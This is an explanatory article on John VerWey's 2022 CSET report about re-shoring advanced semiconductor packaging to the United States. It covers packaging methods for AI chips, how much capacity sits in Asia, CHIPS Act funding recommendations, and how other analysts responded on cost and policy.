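# John VerWey's 2022 report on re-shoring advanced semiconductor packaging

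## What is advanced packaging, and why do AI chips depend on it?

In June 2022, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, published John VerWey's policy report *Re-Shoring Advanced Semiconductor Packaging*. Packaging is the step after fabrication in which a company encloses a chip to protect it and connects it to the rest of a device. By 2022, further gains in chip performance had come to depend on packaging, and VerWey was concerned that the United States was preparing to subsidise new chip factories while most of the world's packaging plants were in Asia.

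### From wafer to working part

Chipmaking has a front end and a back end. In the front end, a factory called a fab builds circuits on wafers, which are discs of silicon (300 mm across for advanced chips). The back end is assembly, test and packaging (ATP). The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, groups the three together in *Advanced Packaging and the Future of Moore's Law* because one company often does all of them at one site.

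A finished wafer carries from a few dozen large circuits to many thousands of small ones, and some do not work. Back-end work therefore begins with a wafer test, in which a machine lowers fine probes onto each circuit's contact pads, runs electrical checks and maps the failures. The packaging plant then grinds the wafer thinner and cuts it into rectangles, or dies. Machines pick out the good dies and attach them to a substrate, the layered base inside the package. The substrate's copper layers carry power and signals between the die and the circuit board. They also spread the wiring out, because contacts on a modern processor die sit roughly a tenth of a millimetre apart, while those on a circuit board are closer to a millimetre apart.

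Next, the plant seals the die in moulded resin or covers it with a metal lid that helps carry heat away. Finally, it tests the packaged part at its rated speed and voltage, often at high and low temperatures, because heat and pressure during assembly can break a die that passed its wafer test.

In conventional packaging, the plant glues a single die face up to a base and connects the two with wire bonds, which are hair-thin gold or copper wires that run from pads near the die's edge. The method is cheap and dependable, but the space along the edge limits the number of wires. The wires are also long by chip standards, so signals need more time and energy to cross them. A later technique, flip-chip, turns the die face down and joins it to the substrate through solder bumps spread across the die's whole surface. Even so, the wiring in packages improved much more slowly than the transistors on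 the dies. CSIS says this led to "communication bottlenecks", in which chips could calculate faster than they could exchange data.

### The main advanced methods

Advanced packaging is a family of methods that join several chips closely in one package to raise performance or cut power use, although the industry also applies the term to some packages that hold a single die. Most chips still don't use it. CSIS cites estimates that 28% of wafers went through advanced packaging in 2020, with a forecast of 35% for 2026.

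Fan-out wafer-level packaging uses no separate substrate. The plant places good dies on a temporary carrier, with gaps between them, and pours resin around them to form an artificial wafer. It then builds thin layers of copper wiring across the dies and the resin. The wiring extends beyond the edge of each die, so the package has room for more contacts than the die alone could hold. The package is also very thin, which suits mobile phones.

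A 2.5D package sets dies side by side on an interposer, a thin sheet of silicon that holds only wiring. Fabs make this wiring with the same kind of equipment they use for chips, so the lines can be far finer than those on a substrate. In chip-on-wafer-on-substrate (CoWoS), the best-known version, the Taiwanese company TSMC mounts chips on a wafer of interposers, cuts up the wafer, and mounts each piece, with its chips, on a substrate. A cheaper variant uses fine wiring only where two dies meet. Intel's embedded multi-die interconnect bridge (EMIB), for example, is a sliver of silicon set into the substrate beneath the neighbouring edges of two dies.

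In 3D stacking, the dies lie on top of one another. Signals travel through the dies in through-silicon vias, which are vertical holes etched in the silicon and filled with copper. Tiny solder bumps usually join one layer to the next. Hybrid bonding joins the layers without solder. The manufacturer polishes two surfaces until they are almost perfectly flat, presses them together so that the insulating material on each side sticks, then heats them so that the facing copper pads expand and fuse. The connections can be less than 10 micrometres apart, several times closer than solder normally allows. However, the process tolerates very little dust, and stacks of any kind have trouble shedding heat from the lower layers.

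### Chiplets and yield

These methods matter more when designers stop putting everything on one die. A chiplet is a small chip designed to be combined with others in one package. One reason to split up a design is that processor cores gain from the newest and most expensive process, while input and output circuits gain little. *US Microelectronics Packaging Ecosystem* (2023) describes combining separately made components as a way to add features and save money now that transistors are so difficult to shrink, but it also warns of new security risks in the packaging supply chain. Another reason is that an ordinary die cannot be larger than the area that circuit-printing machines can expose at one time, which is at most about 858 mm² and is called the reticle limit.

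The third motive is yield, the share of dies that work. Engineers estimate it with a simple formula:

yield = exp(−A × D)

Here A is the die's area and D is the average number of defects per unit area, so their product is the expected number of defects per die. If defects land at random, the exponential is the probability that a die has none, and this is the yield if a single defect ruins a die. At a density of 0.1 defects per cm², a die of 800 mm² (8 cm²) has 0.8 expected defects and a yield of exp(−0.8), or about 45%. A die of 200 mm² has 0.2 expected defects and a yield of exp(−0.2), or about 82%.

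Splitting a large die into four chiplets saves silicon if the manufacturer tests the chiplets before assembly, because a defect then wastes 200 mm² of silicon instead of 800. If a plant assembled four untested chiplets, the chance that all four worked would be 0.82⁴, or about 45%, the same as for the large die. With testing, a fab has to process about 980 mm² of silicon for each working set of four chiplets, compared with about 1,780 mm² for each working large die.

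The formula also omits the cost of packaging and the losses it causes. Those losses can be small in a mature process. Monica Chen of the Taiwanese trade publication DIGITIMES reported yields above 98% in *TSMC CoWoS yields top 98% as capacity expands* (2026). At 98%, the silicon needed for each working set rises only to about 1,000 mm². But when a package fails, every good die inside it is lost, including any memory. Chiplets also need extra circuitry to communicate with one another, and makers of large dies can often switch off a faulty section and sell the rest, so the true gap is narrower than the figures of 45% and 82% suggest.

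### Processors and memory in one package

For AI chips, memory is an even stronger reason to use advanced packaging. Training and running a large model requires moving huge amounts of data between memory and processor, and the processor sits idle whenever the data it needs hasn't arrived. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) speeds up this transfer by stacking memory dies vertically and giving each stack a very wide connection, with 1,024 data lines in the HBM3E generation. That many lines have to be short and tightly spaced, so the stacks must sit right beside the processor.

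Nvidia's B300, an accelerator for AI data centres, combines two processor dies, each close to the reticle limit, with eight stacks of HBM3E in one package. The stacks hold 288 GB in total, more than double the 141 GB of Nvidia's earlier H200, according to *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing supply. The memory stacks are themselves 3D, and the package that joins them to the processors is 2.5D. TSMC assembles that package with a form of CoWoS that uses small silicon bridges in a moulded layer instead of one large sheet of silicon. Epoch AI judges that conventional packaging cannot provide the density of connections these chips need. A customer that cannot get CoWoS capacity therefore cannot use wire bonds or an ordinary flip-chip package instead.

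The memory also makes assembly mistakes more expensive. Epoch AI estimates that by the end of 2025, HBM accounted for about two-thirds of component spending by the four leading US designers of AI chips (Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon), so when a package fails, most of the value lost is likely to be in memory that worked.

### Who packages chips

Outsourced semiconductor assembly and test companies (OSATs), such as ASE of Taiwan and Amkor of the United States, package chips that other firms have made. Integrated device manufacturers (IDMs), such as Intel, design and make their own chips and, according to CSIS's *CHIPS+ and Semiconductor Packaging*, package them in-house. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, the three companies that make HBM, are also IDMs. Foundries make chips that other companies design, and the largest foundry, TSMC, has also become the main packager of AI accelerators. This work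 suits a foundry because making an interposer is more like making a chip than like bonding wires.

Intel now offers its EMIB packaging technology to outside customers, so a chip designer can in principle buy processor dies from TSMC and have Intel package them.

### Does packaging limit the supply of AI chips?

Making an AI accelerator requires processor dies, memory stacks and packaging capacity, and the scarcest of the three limits how many can be made. Epoch AI found that packaging was the main bottleneck in late 2024 and early 2025, when the four US designers took nearly all of TSMC's CoWoS output. TSMC then expanded capacity, and their share fell to between 80% and 85%. A separate Epoch AI estimate, measured by value, puts their share above 90% for 2025 as a whole. By contrast, their share of advanced processor wafers was only about 12%. An AI chip designer short of wafers can outbid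 phone and laptop makers for them, but it can't get much more CoWoS capacity this way because almost no one outside AI uses it. By the second half of 2025, memory had become the tighter constraint, and Epoch AI expected it to remain so through 2027.

Epoch AI's figures stop at the end of 2025, but evidence from 2026 shows that packaging was short again. On the *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), an analyst asked about competition from EMIB-T, a newer version of Intel's bridge. C.C. Wei, TSMC's chief executive, replied that "our packaging capacity is so tight that now it limits my customers' growth." He welcomed the alternative because most of TSMC's business is in wafers, and it can sell more of them if another company packages the chips. An executive has some reason to sound relaxed about a rival, but Wei was also admitting that TSMC could not package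 enough chips for its own customers.

Other reports from 2026 also describe a packaging shortage, but not as the only shortage. In June, executives from Taiwanese suppliers warned of bottlenecks in both memory and advanced packaging, according to Taipei Times' *Artificial intelligence companies warn of bottlenecks* (2026). In September, Chen's *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight* (2026) listed TSMC's two most advanced processes alongside CoWoS as in short supply. The size of the packaging gap is less certain. In *AI: Yet another AI Chip Bottleneck in Asia*, Parekh quotes a news article in which Handel Jones, an analyst at International Business Strategies, put CoWoS output about 30% below demand, but this is one analyst's estimate, reported second-hand. Together, these reports suggest that packaging did hold back AI chips in 2026, along with memory and leading-edge wafers, and that extra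 packaging lines would have helped only customers who could also get the other two.

TSMC is spending heavily to catch up, with a 2026 capital budget of $60 billion to $64 billion. Of that, 10% to 20% goes to a category that combines advanced packaging with testing, mask making and other items. Chen (2026), in *TSMC CoWoS output reportedly to reach at least 200K wafers in 2027*, relayed market talk that output would reach at least 200,000 wafers a month that year, and said packaging equipment takes at least seven to nine months to arrive.

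Wafer counts overstate the relief because packages are growing. On TSMC's October 2026 earnings call, Wei said the company was mass-producing packages five times the reticle limit and developing versions at nine and fourteen times, according to 张's (2026) Chinese-language account, *台积电法说会*. A 300 mm wafer has an area of about 70,700 mm², so even with no waste at its round edge, it can hold sixteen interposers at five times the reticle limit and five at fourteen times.

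Larger packages also need larger substrates, which come from a separate group of suppliers. These include Unimicron of Taiwan, one of the companies that gave the warning in June. Wu (2026) reports in *AI chip upgrades shift substrate supply bottleneck from upstream materials to equipment* that by September the constraint on substrates was moving from raw materials to production equipment. A country that built its own packaging lines would still need substrates to run them.

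## What did VerWey argue and recommend in 2022?

When VerWey's report came out in June 2022, Congress had created a programme of chip subsidies but had not yet funded it. The defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2021, which became law on 1 January 2021, provided for the Commerce Department to help companies pay for semiconductor plants in the United States. VerWey's report uses "CHIPS Act" to mean this unfunded law. By October 2021, Congress was working on a $52 billion bill, with about $39 billion likely to go to new chipmaking capacity, according to VerWey's earlier CSET report, *No Permits, No Fabs*. Negotiations were still under way on 21 June 2022, when Bloomberg Law's *US Chip Industry Sees Niche to Beat China, if Only Congress Acts* described policymakers as focused on making chips rather than on the back-end work. Congress approved the money that August in the CHIPS and Science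 Act.

VerWey worked for the US Trade Representative, the US International Trade Commission and the Commerce Department before he joined Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, a federal research laboratory, as an adviser on East Asia. His work there supported export controls, supply chain security and non-proliferation, according to the biography in CSET's *Bringing the Chipmakers Home*. He wrote for CSET as a consultant, and a later CSET event page, *Betting the House*, lists him as a non-resident fellow.

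In *No Permits, No Fabs*, which dealt with the front end, VerWey had found that the United States was building fewer fabs than the rest of the world, and more slowly, partly because permit reviews took so long. Other CSET research had concluded that well-targeted subsidies, combined with regulatory and workforce support, could reverse the decline in US chipmaking capacity since 1990. The packaging report extended this work to the back end. VerWey also wrote a shorter version of the report for the trade publication Semiconductor Digest.

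### Why packaging moved to Asia, and why it began to matter

VerWey wrote in the executive summary on CSET's website that companies had long regarded packaging as labour-intensive work that added little value, and so moved it overseas, mostly to Asia. CSIS likewise attributes the move to lower labour costs, and also to closeness to the electronics assembly plants where most chips end up. The second reason complicates re-shoring, because a US packaging plant would often have to send its finished chips back across the Pacific.

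For decades, the number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years, a trend known as Moore's law that made chips faster and cheaper. VerWey also argued that as this trend slowed, companies looked to packaging for further gains and invested heavily in the equipment and materials it requires. The AI accelerators described above are an example of this.

VerWey also predicted that advances in packaging would help decide who leads the semiconductor industry and how far other emerging technologies can develop. The prediction concerns know-how as much as the location of plants. CSIS says leading US packaging companies such as Amkor have nearly all of their advanced capacity in Asia.

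### How much packaging is in the United States?

Third, VerWey argued that the United States has little packaging capacity and few of the companies that supply packaging plants. In a 2023 follow-up paper, *Betting the House*, he put roughly 81% of the world's ATP capacity in Asia and 3% in the United States.

CSIS credits the 81% to Boston Consulting Group. The 3% was published before VerWey's first report. In March 2022, the electronics trade publication SMT007 Magazine (2022) printed a chart that gave North America 3% of packaging and credited the US Department of Defense. That chart covers a larger area than VerWey's figure, so the match may be a coincidence of rounding, or both may come from the same estimate.

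The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security later published a lower estimate. In *Assessment of the Status of the Microelectronics Industrial Base* (2023), it estimated that the United States assembles, tests and packages less than 2% of the world's chips, measured by revenue. The bureau used industry data and a compulsory survey answered by 194 organisations. In a 2023 conference presentation, IBM Research put US activity at about $1 billion of a worldwide outsourced packaging market of roughly $40 billion.

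Other published figures make the US position look much stronger, but they measure different things:

| What the figure measures | US share | Source |
|---|---|---|
| ATP capacity | 3% | Semi-Literate |
| ATP work, measured by chip revenue | under 2% | Bureau of Industry and Security |
| Outsourced packaging market | about 2.5% | IBM Research |
| OSAT revenue of companies with US headquarters, wherever their plants are | 15% | Bureau of Industry and Security |
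| ATP sites of US-based IDMs (11 of 59) | about 19% | Semi-Literate |
| Assembly and packaging sites of survey respondents | 26% | Bureau of Industry and Security |

Capacity is how much work plants could do, even if they are idle. A revenue-based measure gives an expensive processor more weight than a cheap sensor. IBM Research's figure covers only outsourced work, so it leaves out Intel's in-house plants, which VerWey counts among the main sources of US capacity. Rounding also matters with numbers this small. Still, the US share of the world's packaging is very small on all three measures.

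The 15% reflects where companies have their headquarters. Nearly all of it belongs to Amkor, which has most of its capacity abroad. Site counts are also misleading, because a small workshop counts as much as a huge factory. VerWey describes the US sites as mainly Intel's own plants and boutique facilities for the defence industry, but Intel's largest assembly and test factory is in Vietnam, where it employs 2,800 people. The bureau could survey only organisations that operate in the United States, which probably raises the US share of reported sites.

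In VerWey's count, which uses 2021 data, the other 48 of the 59 IDM sites are abroad, including 11 in the Philippines, 10 in Malaysia and 9 in China. The Bureau of Industry and Security estimates that 85% of the chips sold by US-based companies are packaged in Taiwan, China, South Korea or Malaysia, and nearly half in Taiwan or China.

None of these shares distinguishes advanced from conventional packaging, so VerWey's claim that advanced packaging is just as scarce in the United States has weaker evidence than his claim about packaging as a whole. CSIS's account of Amkor and its peers does support the claim about advanced packaging.

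Substrates are at least as concentrated. According to Semi-Literate, 95% of the leading suppliers are in Asia and no US supplier is among the top 20 by market share. The data are from 2020 and count suppliers rather than output. VerWey singles out substrates that use Ajinomoto build-up film, an insulating material that packages for AI processors need in large quantities. Almost all production is in Asia, and the material had been in short supply for years.

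Printed circuit boards follow the same pattern, with 80% of capacity in China and 4% in the United States. VerWey quotes an industry analyst who thought the United States was 20 years behind Asia in making advanced circuit boards and 30 years behind in making substrates. This is one person's estimate of something hard to measure, but the capacity shares also suggest that the United States is behind.

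### Would new fabs be enough?

VerWey concluded that the United States had to expand packaging along with fabrication to make its chip supply more secure. In a follow-up paper, he argues that federal subsidies for making advanced chips in Arizona, for example, do little for the resilience of the supply chain if the chips still have to go to Asia for packaging.

Semi-Literate reports that GlobalFoundries in New York and Texas Instruments in Texas already send most of their US-made chips to Southeast Asia and China for packaging. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security, US fabs make 12% of the world's chips by revenue, more than six times the US share of packaging. New fabs would widen that gap unless US packaging grew too.

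VerWey's conclusion that fabs alone would do little for security rests on a judgement about which dangers matter, as well as on evidence of a shortage of US packaging. It is most convincing if one event could stop both the Asian fabs that a US fab is meant to replace and the Asian plants that would package its chips. VerWey's later paper explicitly assumes this, reasoning that many of the same geographic risks threaten both.

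However, a war or blockade that closed packaging plants in Taiwan would not necessarily close those in Malaysia or the Philippines. A US fab whose chips needed only ordinary packages could keep using those plants, so the fab would add some security by itself. The judgement is sounder for AI accelerators, because TSMC does most of their packaging and few other companies could take over the work.

Others had raised the problem before VerWey. In June 2021, the federal government published a review of chip manufacturing and advanced packaging that recommended Congress fund the new subsidy programme. Before Congress did so, the electronics trade association IPC made much the same case as VerWey in *New Study Finds Semiconductor Supply Chain Will Remain Vulnerable*. IPC's members had a commercial interest in the outcome, which gives VerWey's separate analysis some added value.

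### What VerWey recommended

VerWey recommended that the Commerce Department spend part of its semiconductor incentive money on advanced packaging. The relevant chapter of the U.S. Code, *Creating Helpful Incentives to Produce Semiconductors for America* (2021), listed assembly, testing and advanced packaging among the activities that Commerce could support, but reserved no share for any of them, so Commerce could legally have given all the money to fabs.

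To get a grant, a packaging company would have to propose a specific plant and show that a state or local government had offered it an incentive. It would also need commitments on worker training and a plan to keep the plant running without further federal aid. Commerce would set the amount, up to $3 billion per project unless the president certified that more was necessary, and could recover the money if the company missed its deadlines.

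The requirement to manage without further aid is hard for packaging plants to meet. A grant could cover construction and some operating costs, but after the money ran out, the plant would still have to pay American wages in a business with thin margins.

Even VerWey's own research centre, CSET, gave some kinds of chipmaking priority over packaging. Its *Recommendations to the U.S. Department of Commerce* described reliance on East Asian ATP capacity as a threat to economic and national security, but ranked the most advanced logic chips first for manufacturing incentives and DRAM, the main type of computer memory, second.

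VerWey wanted Commerce to prefer applications for new fab subsidies that included a packaging plant on the same site. Commerce would not have needed a new law to do this. It could approve only projects it judged to be in the national interest and had wide discretion over the size of each grant, so it could have treated on-site packaging as a reason to approve a project or pay more. Companies seeking fab subsidies would then have had a reason to build packaging capacity that they might otherwise have put in Asia.

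The approach suits IDMs and foundries, especially those that already make interposers with fab equipment. It does less for an OSAT such as Amkor, which has no fab and would have to apply for a packaging plant alone or work with a fab owner. A packaging plant next to a fab may also serve mainly that fab's customers, leaving smaller US chipmakers no better off. The site also has to be big enough. In *No Permits, No Fabs*, VerWey had listed nearby land for suppliers among a modern fab's basic needs.

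Congress moved partly in this direction when it funded the programme in August 2022. The amended law, titled *Semiconductor incentives* in the U.S. Code, requires applicants to have a plan to deal with supply chain risks, including a lack of geographic diversity among their suppliers. A fab owner that sent every wafer to one Asian country for packaging would have to address that dependence in its plan, although the law does not mention packaging on the same site.

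VerWey also wanted the money to strengthen companies that supply packaging plants, such as substrate makers. Without US substrate makers, new packaging plants would still depend on Asia, but a substrate maker has little reason to build in a country with few packaging plants to buy its products. The Bureau of Industry and Security linked the small number of US sources of packaging materials to the lack of US packaging. Subsidising packaging plants and their suppliers at about the same time is one way to address this, because each is then more likely to find a supplier or customer nearby.

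In June 2022 it was unclear whether substrate makers could apply for Commerce Department funding. The law covered facilities "relating to" advanced packaging, which might have included them, but it did not name suppliers of materials. Congress removed most of the doubt that August by allowing Commerce to fund materials used to make semiconductors, along with manufacturing equipment. VerWey's follow-up paper suggests that officials could use this power to encourage Samsung's substrate subsidiary to build in Texas, near Samsung's existing foundry.

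VerWey's last recommendation was to create federal programmes for packaging innovation. He expected advances in chiplets, wafer-level packaging and the automation of packaging equipment. The 2021 law was stricter on research than on plants, because it required Commerce to set up a National Advanced Packaging Manufacturing Program (NAPMP) once Congress supplied the money. The programme would be under the head of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the federal measurement agency. The U.S. Code tasked it with strengthening US testing, assembly and packaging, but did not specify how much it should spend.

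The same law called for a national semiconductor technology centre, which government and industry would run together. The centre would conduct research and build prototypes, including for packaging, and set up a fund to invest in start-ups. A small company with a new way to join chiplets could seek the centre's help with a prototype and money from the fund to bring it to market.

Of VerWey's three research areas, automation is the most closely related to why packaging left the United States. If machines do more of the work, wages make up less of the cost, and a US plant is at less of a disadvantage. The Bureau of Industry and Security later recommended incentives for automation for this reason, saying that automation could bridge the cost gap. But packaging companies in Asia can buy the same machines, and automation doesn't reduce the extra cost of building a plant in the United States.

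## Was re-shoring worth the cost, and how did others respond?

Packaging companies earn thin margins, and a plant in the United States costs more to build and run than one in Asia. Scott Sikorski of IBM Research raised this objection at an industry conference in March 2023. In *A Framework for reshoring of the Outsourced Assembly and Test (OSAT) industry* (2023), he put the average gross margins of the three largest OSATs at between 14% and 18% over five years. Gross margin is the share of revenue left after the direct costs of production. Nearly all of these companies' plants were in Asia, so a US plant would probably have a lower margin.

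Sikorski also doubted that an OSAT could keep paying for new equipment. Amkor spent an estimated $780 million on packaging plant and equipment in 2021, more than its net income of $646 million. This comparison understates Amkor's ability to pay a little, because net income is calculated after subtracting depreciation, which uses no cash. Amkor earned $1,121 million before interest, tax, depreciation and amortisation, which covered the spending but left only about $340 million for everything else.

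Demand was weak as well. Most US customers were not asking OSATs to produce in the US, according to Sikorski, and foreign customers cared even less. Makers of substrates and moulding compound had built their plants in Asia to be near the packaging companies. Sikorski feared that neither these suppliers nor the packaging companies would move first.

Dan Kim, who was chief economist of the Commerce Department's CHIPS Program Office, which handed out the subsidies, ran into the same problem with fabs. In ChinaTalk's *The Future of Economic Security with Dan Kim and Chris Miller*, he recalled Taiwanese suppliers telling him to come back when there was a third US fab, because until then it made more sense for them to export from Taiwan.

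### What would a plant cost?

VerWey accepted much of this. In *Betting the House*, which he also published in his newsletter, Semi-Literate, he added that American workers lacked the skills for packaging. The United States had too few plants for him to estimate the cost of a new one from them, so he collected figures from company filings and news reports, mostly about Asia.

| Facility | Location | Amount | What the amount measures |
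|---|---|---|---|
| Intel ATP plant | China | $851 million | Value of the assets |
| Same plant, moved | Another country | $650 million to $875 million | Intel's estimate of the cost of moving |
| Plants of Amkor, Micron, onsemi, Qorvo and Texas Instruments | China | $200 million to $570 million | Value of each company's assets |
| Intel ATP plant | Vietnam | $1.5 billion | Total investment |
| Intel ATP plant | Malaysia | $7 billion | Planned investment |
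| Samsung Electro-Mechanics substrate plant | Vietnam | $910 million | Reported spending |
| Advanced substrate plant | United States | Over $1 billion | Industry analysts' estimate |

VerWey treated the Chinese figures as a minimum because China has low wages and generous subsidies. He assumed US costs would be at least double and concluded each new high-volume plant would cost between $750 million and $1.5 billion, before operating expenses.

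VerWey's cost range is loosely derived. Doubling the asset values of the five smaller owners gives $400 million to $1.14 billion, and doubling Intel's gives $1.7 billion. His range fits a Chinese plant worth $375 million to $750 million, near the middle of his examples, but he does not explain how he chose it. Asset values in company accounts also tend to fall as equipment ages, so they can understate the price of a new plant. Intel's Malaysian project costs more than four times the top of the range, even though building is cheaper there. The range is more useful for an ordinary high-volume plant than for the biggest projects.

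Substrates would add substantially to the cost of re-shoring. On VerWey's figures, a substrate plant costs about as much as a packaging plant. Sikorski expected suppliers' plants to cost much less than the packaging plants they served, which may be true for moulding compound. VerWey also cited a forecast that the world would need 185 million square feet of advanced substrate manufacturing space by 2025 but would have only 145 million. One Japanese company planned to spend $1.6 billion on a plant of about 2 million square feet. Filling the gap of 40 million square feet would take twenty such plants and $32 billion. The United States did not have to fill all of it, but filling a quarter would have cost $8 billion.

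### How many plants would it take?

Sikorski worked out what it would take to bring 20% of the outsourced packaging business to the United States. With a world market of about $40 billion, the US share would be $8 billion, of which the country already had about $1 billion. Sikorski put a full-scale plant at about $0.5 billion:

(8 − 1) / 0.5 = 14 more plants

The $0.5 billion is presumably a plant's yearly revenue, because the calculation only works if plants and the market are measured in the same units. At VerWey's $750 million to $1.5 billion each, fourteen plants would cost roughly $10 billion to $21 billion, or between a quarter and a little over half of the $39 billion Congress set aside for manufacturing incentives. This estimate is rough because it combines Sikorski's plant size, based on revenue, with VerWey's, based on asset value, and they may have had different kinds of plant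 in mind. It also leaves out substrates and running costs.

Taxpayers would have paid only part of this cost. Kim said a project's usual support was a grant of 5% to 15% of its cost plus a 25% tax credit, which Congress later raised to 35%. If packaging plants received both, with the credit at 25%, fourteen plants would cost the public about $3 billion to $8 billion.

It is less clear that companies would have built the plants on those terms. If a US plant costs twice as much as an Asian one, support worth 30% to 40% of its price would leave the owner to pay between a fifth and two-fifths of the extra cost, and then higher wages every year out of a thin margin. Sikorski therefore listed continuing subsidies among the conditions for success, along with heavy automation and American electronics companies that insist on US packaging, perhaps because the government makes them. Continuing subsidies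 would conflict with the CHIPS Act's rule that plants must manage without further aid.

Sujai Shivakumar and Christopher Borges of CSIS responded to the cost objection by arguing that low margins and high US costs had kept conventional packaging out of the country, but that advanced packaging earns more and uses less labour, and so could cover its costs there on a large scale. They cited estimates that advanced packaging brought in 45% of packaging revenue in 2020 but used only 28% of wafers, so it earned about twice as much per wafer as conventional packaging.

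Higher revenue does not guarantee higher profit in the United States, because the equipment also costs more and Asian plants charge the same premium. But the companies that spend most on packaging can absorb the cost more easily than an OSAT can. According to the estimates Sikorski used, Intel spent $3.5 billion on packaging plant and equipment in 2021 and TSMC spent about $3 billion, each roughly four times Amkor's spending or more. Both also earn money from making the chips. The cost objection is therefore much stronger against a US plant for cheap, ordinary chips than against a fab owner's US plant for AI processors.

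### Near-shoring and work with allies

Where re-shoring is uneconomical, VerWey recommended near-shoring, which means moving production to a nearby or friendly country. He wanted some of the federal money to go to allies for this. His example was Mexico, where some border states were trying to win more of the electronics supply chain and officials planned incentives for chip suppliers in 2023. With a packaging plant in Mexico, US-made chips would not have to cross the Pacific, but the plant's substrates would still have to come from Asia until someone made them closer by.

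The Commerce Department divided the work in a similar way. *US Microelectronics Packaging Ecosystem* reports that the CHIPS Program Office planned several high-volume advanced packaging plants in the United States, but wanted conventional packaging to move from "countries of concern" to allies and partners. Kim later said the office could not properly fund conventional packaging or materials. Materials suppliers did not qualify for the tax credit, so the office would have had to cover about 40% of their costs through grants alone.

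Kim defended the reliance on allies. He said the United States could make all its own circuit boards, but the money might do more good elsewhere. The historian Chris Miller, his fellow guest on ChinaTalk, asked how this reliance differed from the offshoring of the 1990s and 2000s, which had left the country dependent on a few regions.

Kim's distinction between kinds of chips provides part of an answer. Three companies make DRAM to common standards, so a buyer who loses one supplier can turn to another, and Kim was content to leave much of that work to allies. Buyers of advanced processors can't switch as easily because each design is tied to one foundry's process. By the same test, wire bonding can reasonably be spread among friendly countries, while the case for a second location, in the United States or elsewhere, is much stronger for CoWoS.

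Hideki Tomoshige, also writing for CSIS, went further. Besides encouraging companies to spread their packaging beyond China and Taiwan, Tomoshige proposed US targets for conventional packaging and limits on how much of the work companies could send abroad. Such limits would be hard to apply because, until new plants opened, the US would have too little capacity to package most of the wafers its fabs make. They would also place the greatest burden on the packaging that makes the least money.

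### What should the money buy first?

In a November 2021 study, IPC gave substrates the highest priority. It argued that the attempt to reduce supply risk would fail if North America made more advanced chips by 2024 without also expanding substrate production and assembly. It also wanted support for circuit boards and the assembly of finished hardware, an approach it called "silicon-to-systems". SMT007 Magazine later printed the main points from the study's 28 recommendations.

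However, a US substrate plant that opened before the packaging plants would have to sell to Asia and compete with larger companies while paying American costs. IPC also reported that 84% of electronics industry leaders thought government supply chain programmes needed significant investment in advanced packaging (*CHIPS Act Implementation Requires Strong Focus on "Advanced Packaging," Industry Leaders Say*). The survey measured industry opinion, so it is weaker evidence that the country needed this investment.

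Concern about packaging crossed party lines. In March 2023, the America First Policy Institute, a think tank founded by former officials of the first Trump administration, warned in *Back-end Semiconductor Packaging In the CHIPS & Science Act* that the CHIPS Act would miss its purpose if Commerce neglected the back end. The brief recommended research based on existing American intellectual property, training for technicians, the appointment of packaging experts to advisory committees, and a focus on advanced packaging, none of which would directly pay for a plant. It overstates the contrast between the two ends of the industry. It says the United States has nearly half of the world's front-end production, but the Bureau of Industry and Security puts the figure at 12%. It also says no company does high-volume packaging in the country, although CSIS lists Intel as an exception.

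In *After the CHIPS Act* (2022), Vishnu Kannan and Jacob Feldgoise of the Carnegie Endowment, another Washington think tank, were more interested in how Commerce would decide what to fund. They agreed with VerWey that the law allowed spending on packaging without requiring it. But they could find no clear process in Commerce's strategy for balancing fabs against packaging, and feared that the department would overfund fabs. They proposed setting a measurable target. For example, the government might decide what share of military electronics production should continue through a supply shock in East Asia, then work out how much of each kind of capacity that would take.

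This is a better starting point than Sikorski's 20%, a round number not tied to any particular danger. Sikorski used it to raise much the same question of what problem re-shoring was meant to solve. If the aim was to supply the armed forces, fourteen large plants would be far too many. Many small US OSATs already served that market, and *US Microelectronics Packaging Ecosystem* likewise rates the defence sector's dependence on foreign packaging as low. If the aim was to protect the supply of phones, cars and AI systems, the United States would need large capacity at every stage, possibly including the assembly of finished products.

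Defence orders may not be enough to keep new plants busy. In 2025 Jim Will told the trade publication I-Connect007, in a discussion of a workshop for defence suppliers, that national security was driving the work for now but that its success would eventually depend on steady market demand.

Kannan and Feldgoise also described limits to what re-shoring could achieve. They wrote that keeping production going through a crisis in East Asia would require enough fabs and packaging plants outside the affected area, though not necessarily in the United States. Companies would also have to adjust their orders quickly, and shipping would have to cope. A packaging plant in Arizona would not have prevented carmakers' chip shortage during the pandemic, which happened largely because they had cancelled orders.

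The risk of sabotage is a stronger reason to prefer US soil. Kannan and Feldgoise thought packaging might be an easier target than fabrication, because altering a chip in the fab requires at least one new set of masks, the stencils that define its circuits. They cited an estimate that China accounted for at least 38% of the value added by ATP worldwide in 2019. A foreign government would find it harder to tamper with a US plant on a large scale, though the plant would still be vulnerable to hacking and disloyal employees. Moving the work from China to an allied country would also remove much of this risk.

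### Who used VerWey's report?

Many of these positions resemble VerWey's, but there is little sign that they came from his report, and IPC's study was published seven months before it. Few sources respond to the report directly. *US Microelectronics Packaging Ecosystem* cites it on two technical subjects, packaging equipment and underfill (the resin that fills the gaps around solder bumps). It also warns that chips from new US fabs will have to go abroad for packaging unless US packaging capacity grows too, but does not credit VerWey for this point.

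VerWey's later work drew some attention. CSET held an event at which he discussed *Betting the House* with Yan Zheng of In-Q-Tel, a firm that invests in technology for US intelligence agencies. CSIS's *Can Semiconductor Reshoring Prime a U.S. Manufacturing Renaissance?* quotes him on a related subject, how new fabs attract suppliers to the area, but not on the packaging report. In August 2025 the National Defense University (2025) presented a study with four policies for bringing advanced assembly and test back to the United States. This shows that the idea was still under discussion three years after VerWey's report, but not where the university's researchers got it.

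CSET's own submission to the Commerce Department comes closest to VerWey's recommendations. CSET advised Commerce to increase US advanced packaging capacity and the supply of packaging equipment and materials, and to focus research on the same three areas VerWey chose. It also suggested using some of the money to encourage joint ventures between a substrate maker and an OSAT, a chipmaker or a circuit board company. Such a venture would ease the problem of who moves first, because the substrate plant would have a customer from the start.

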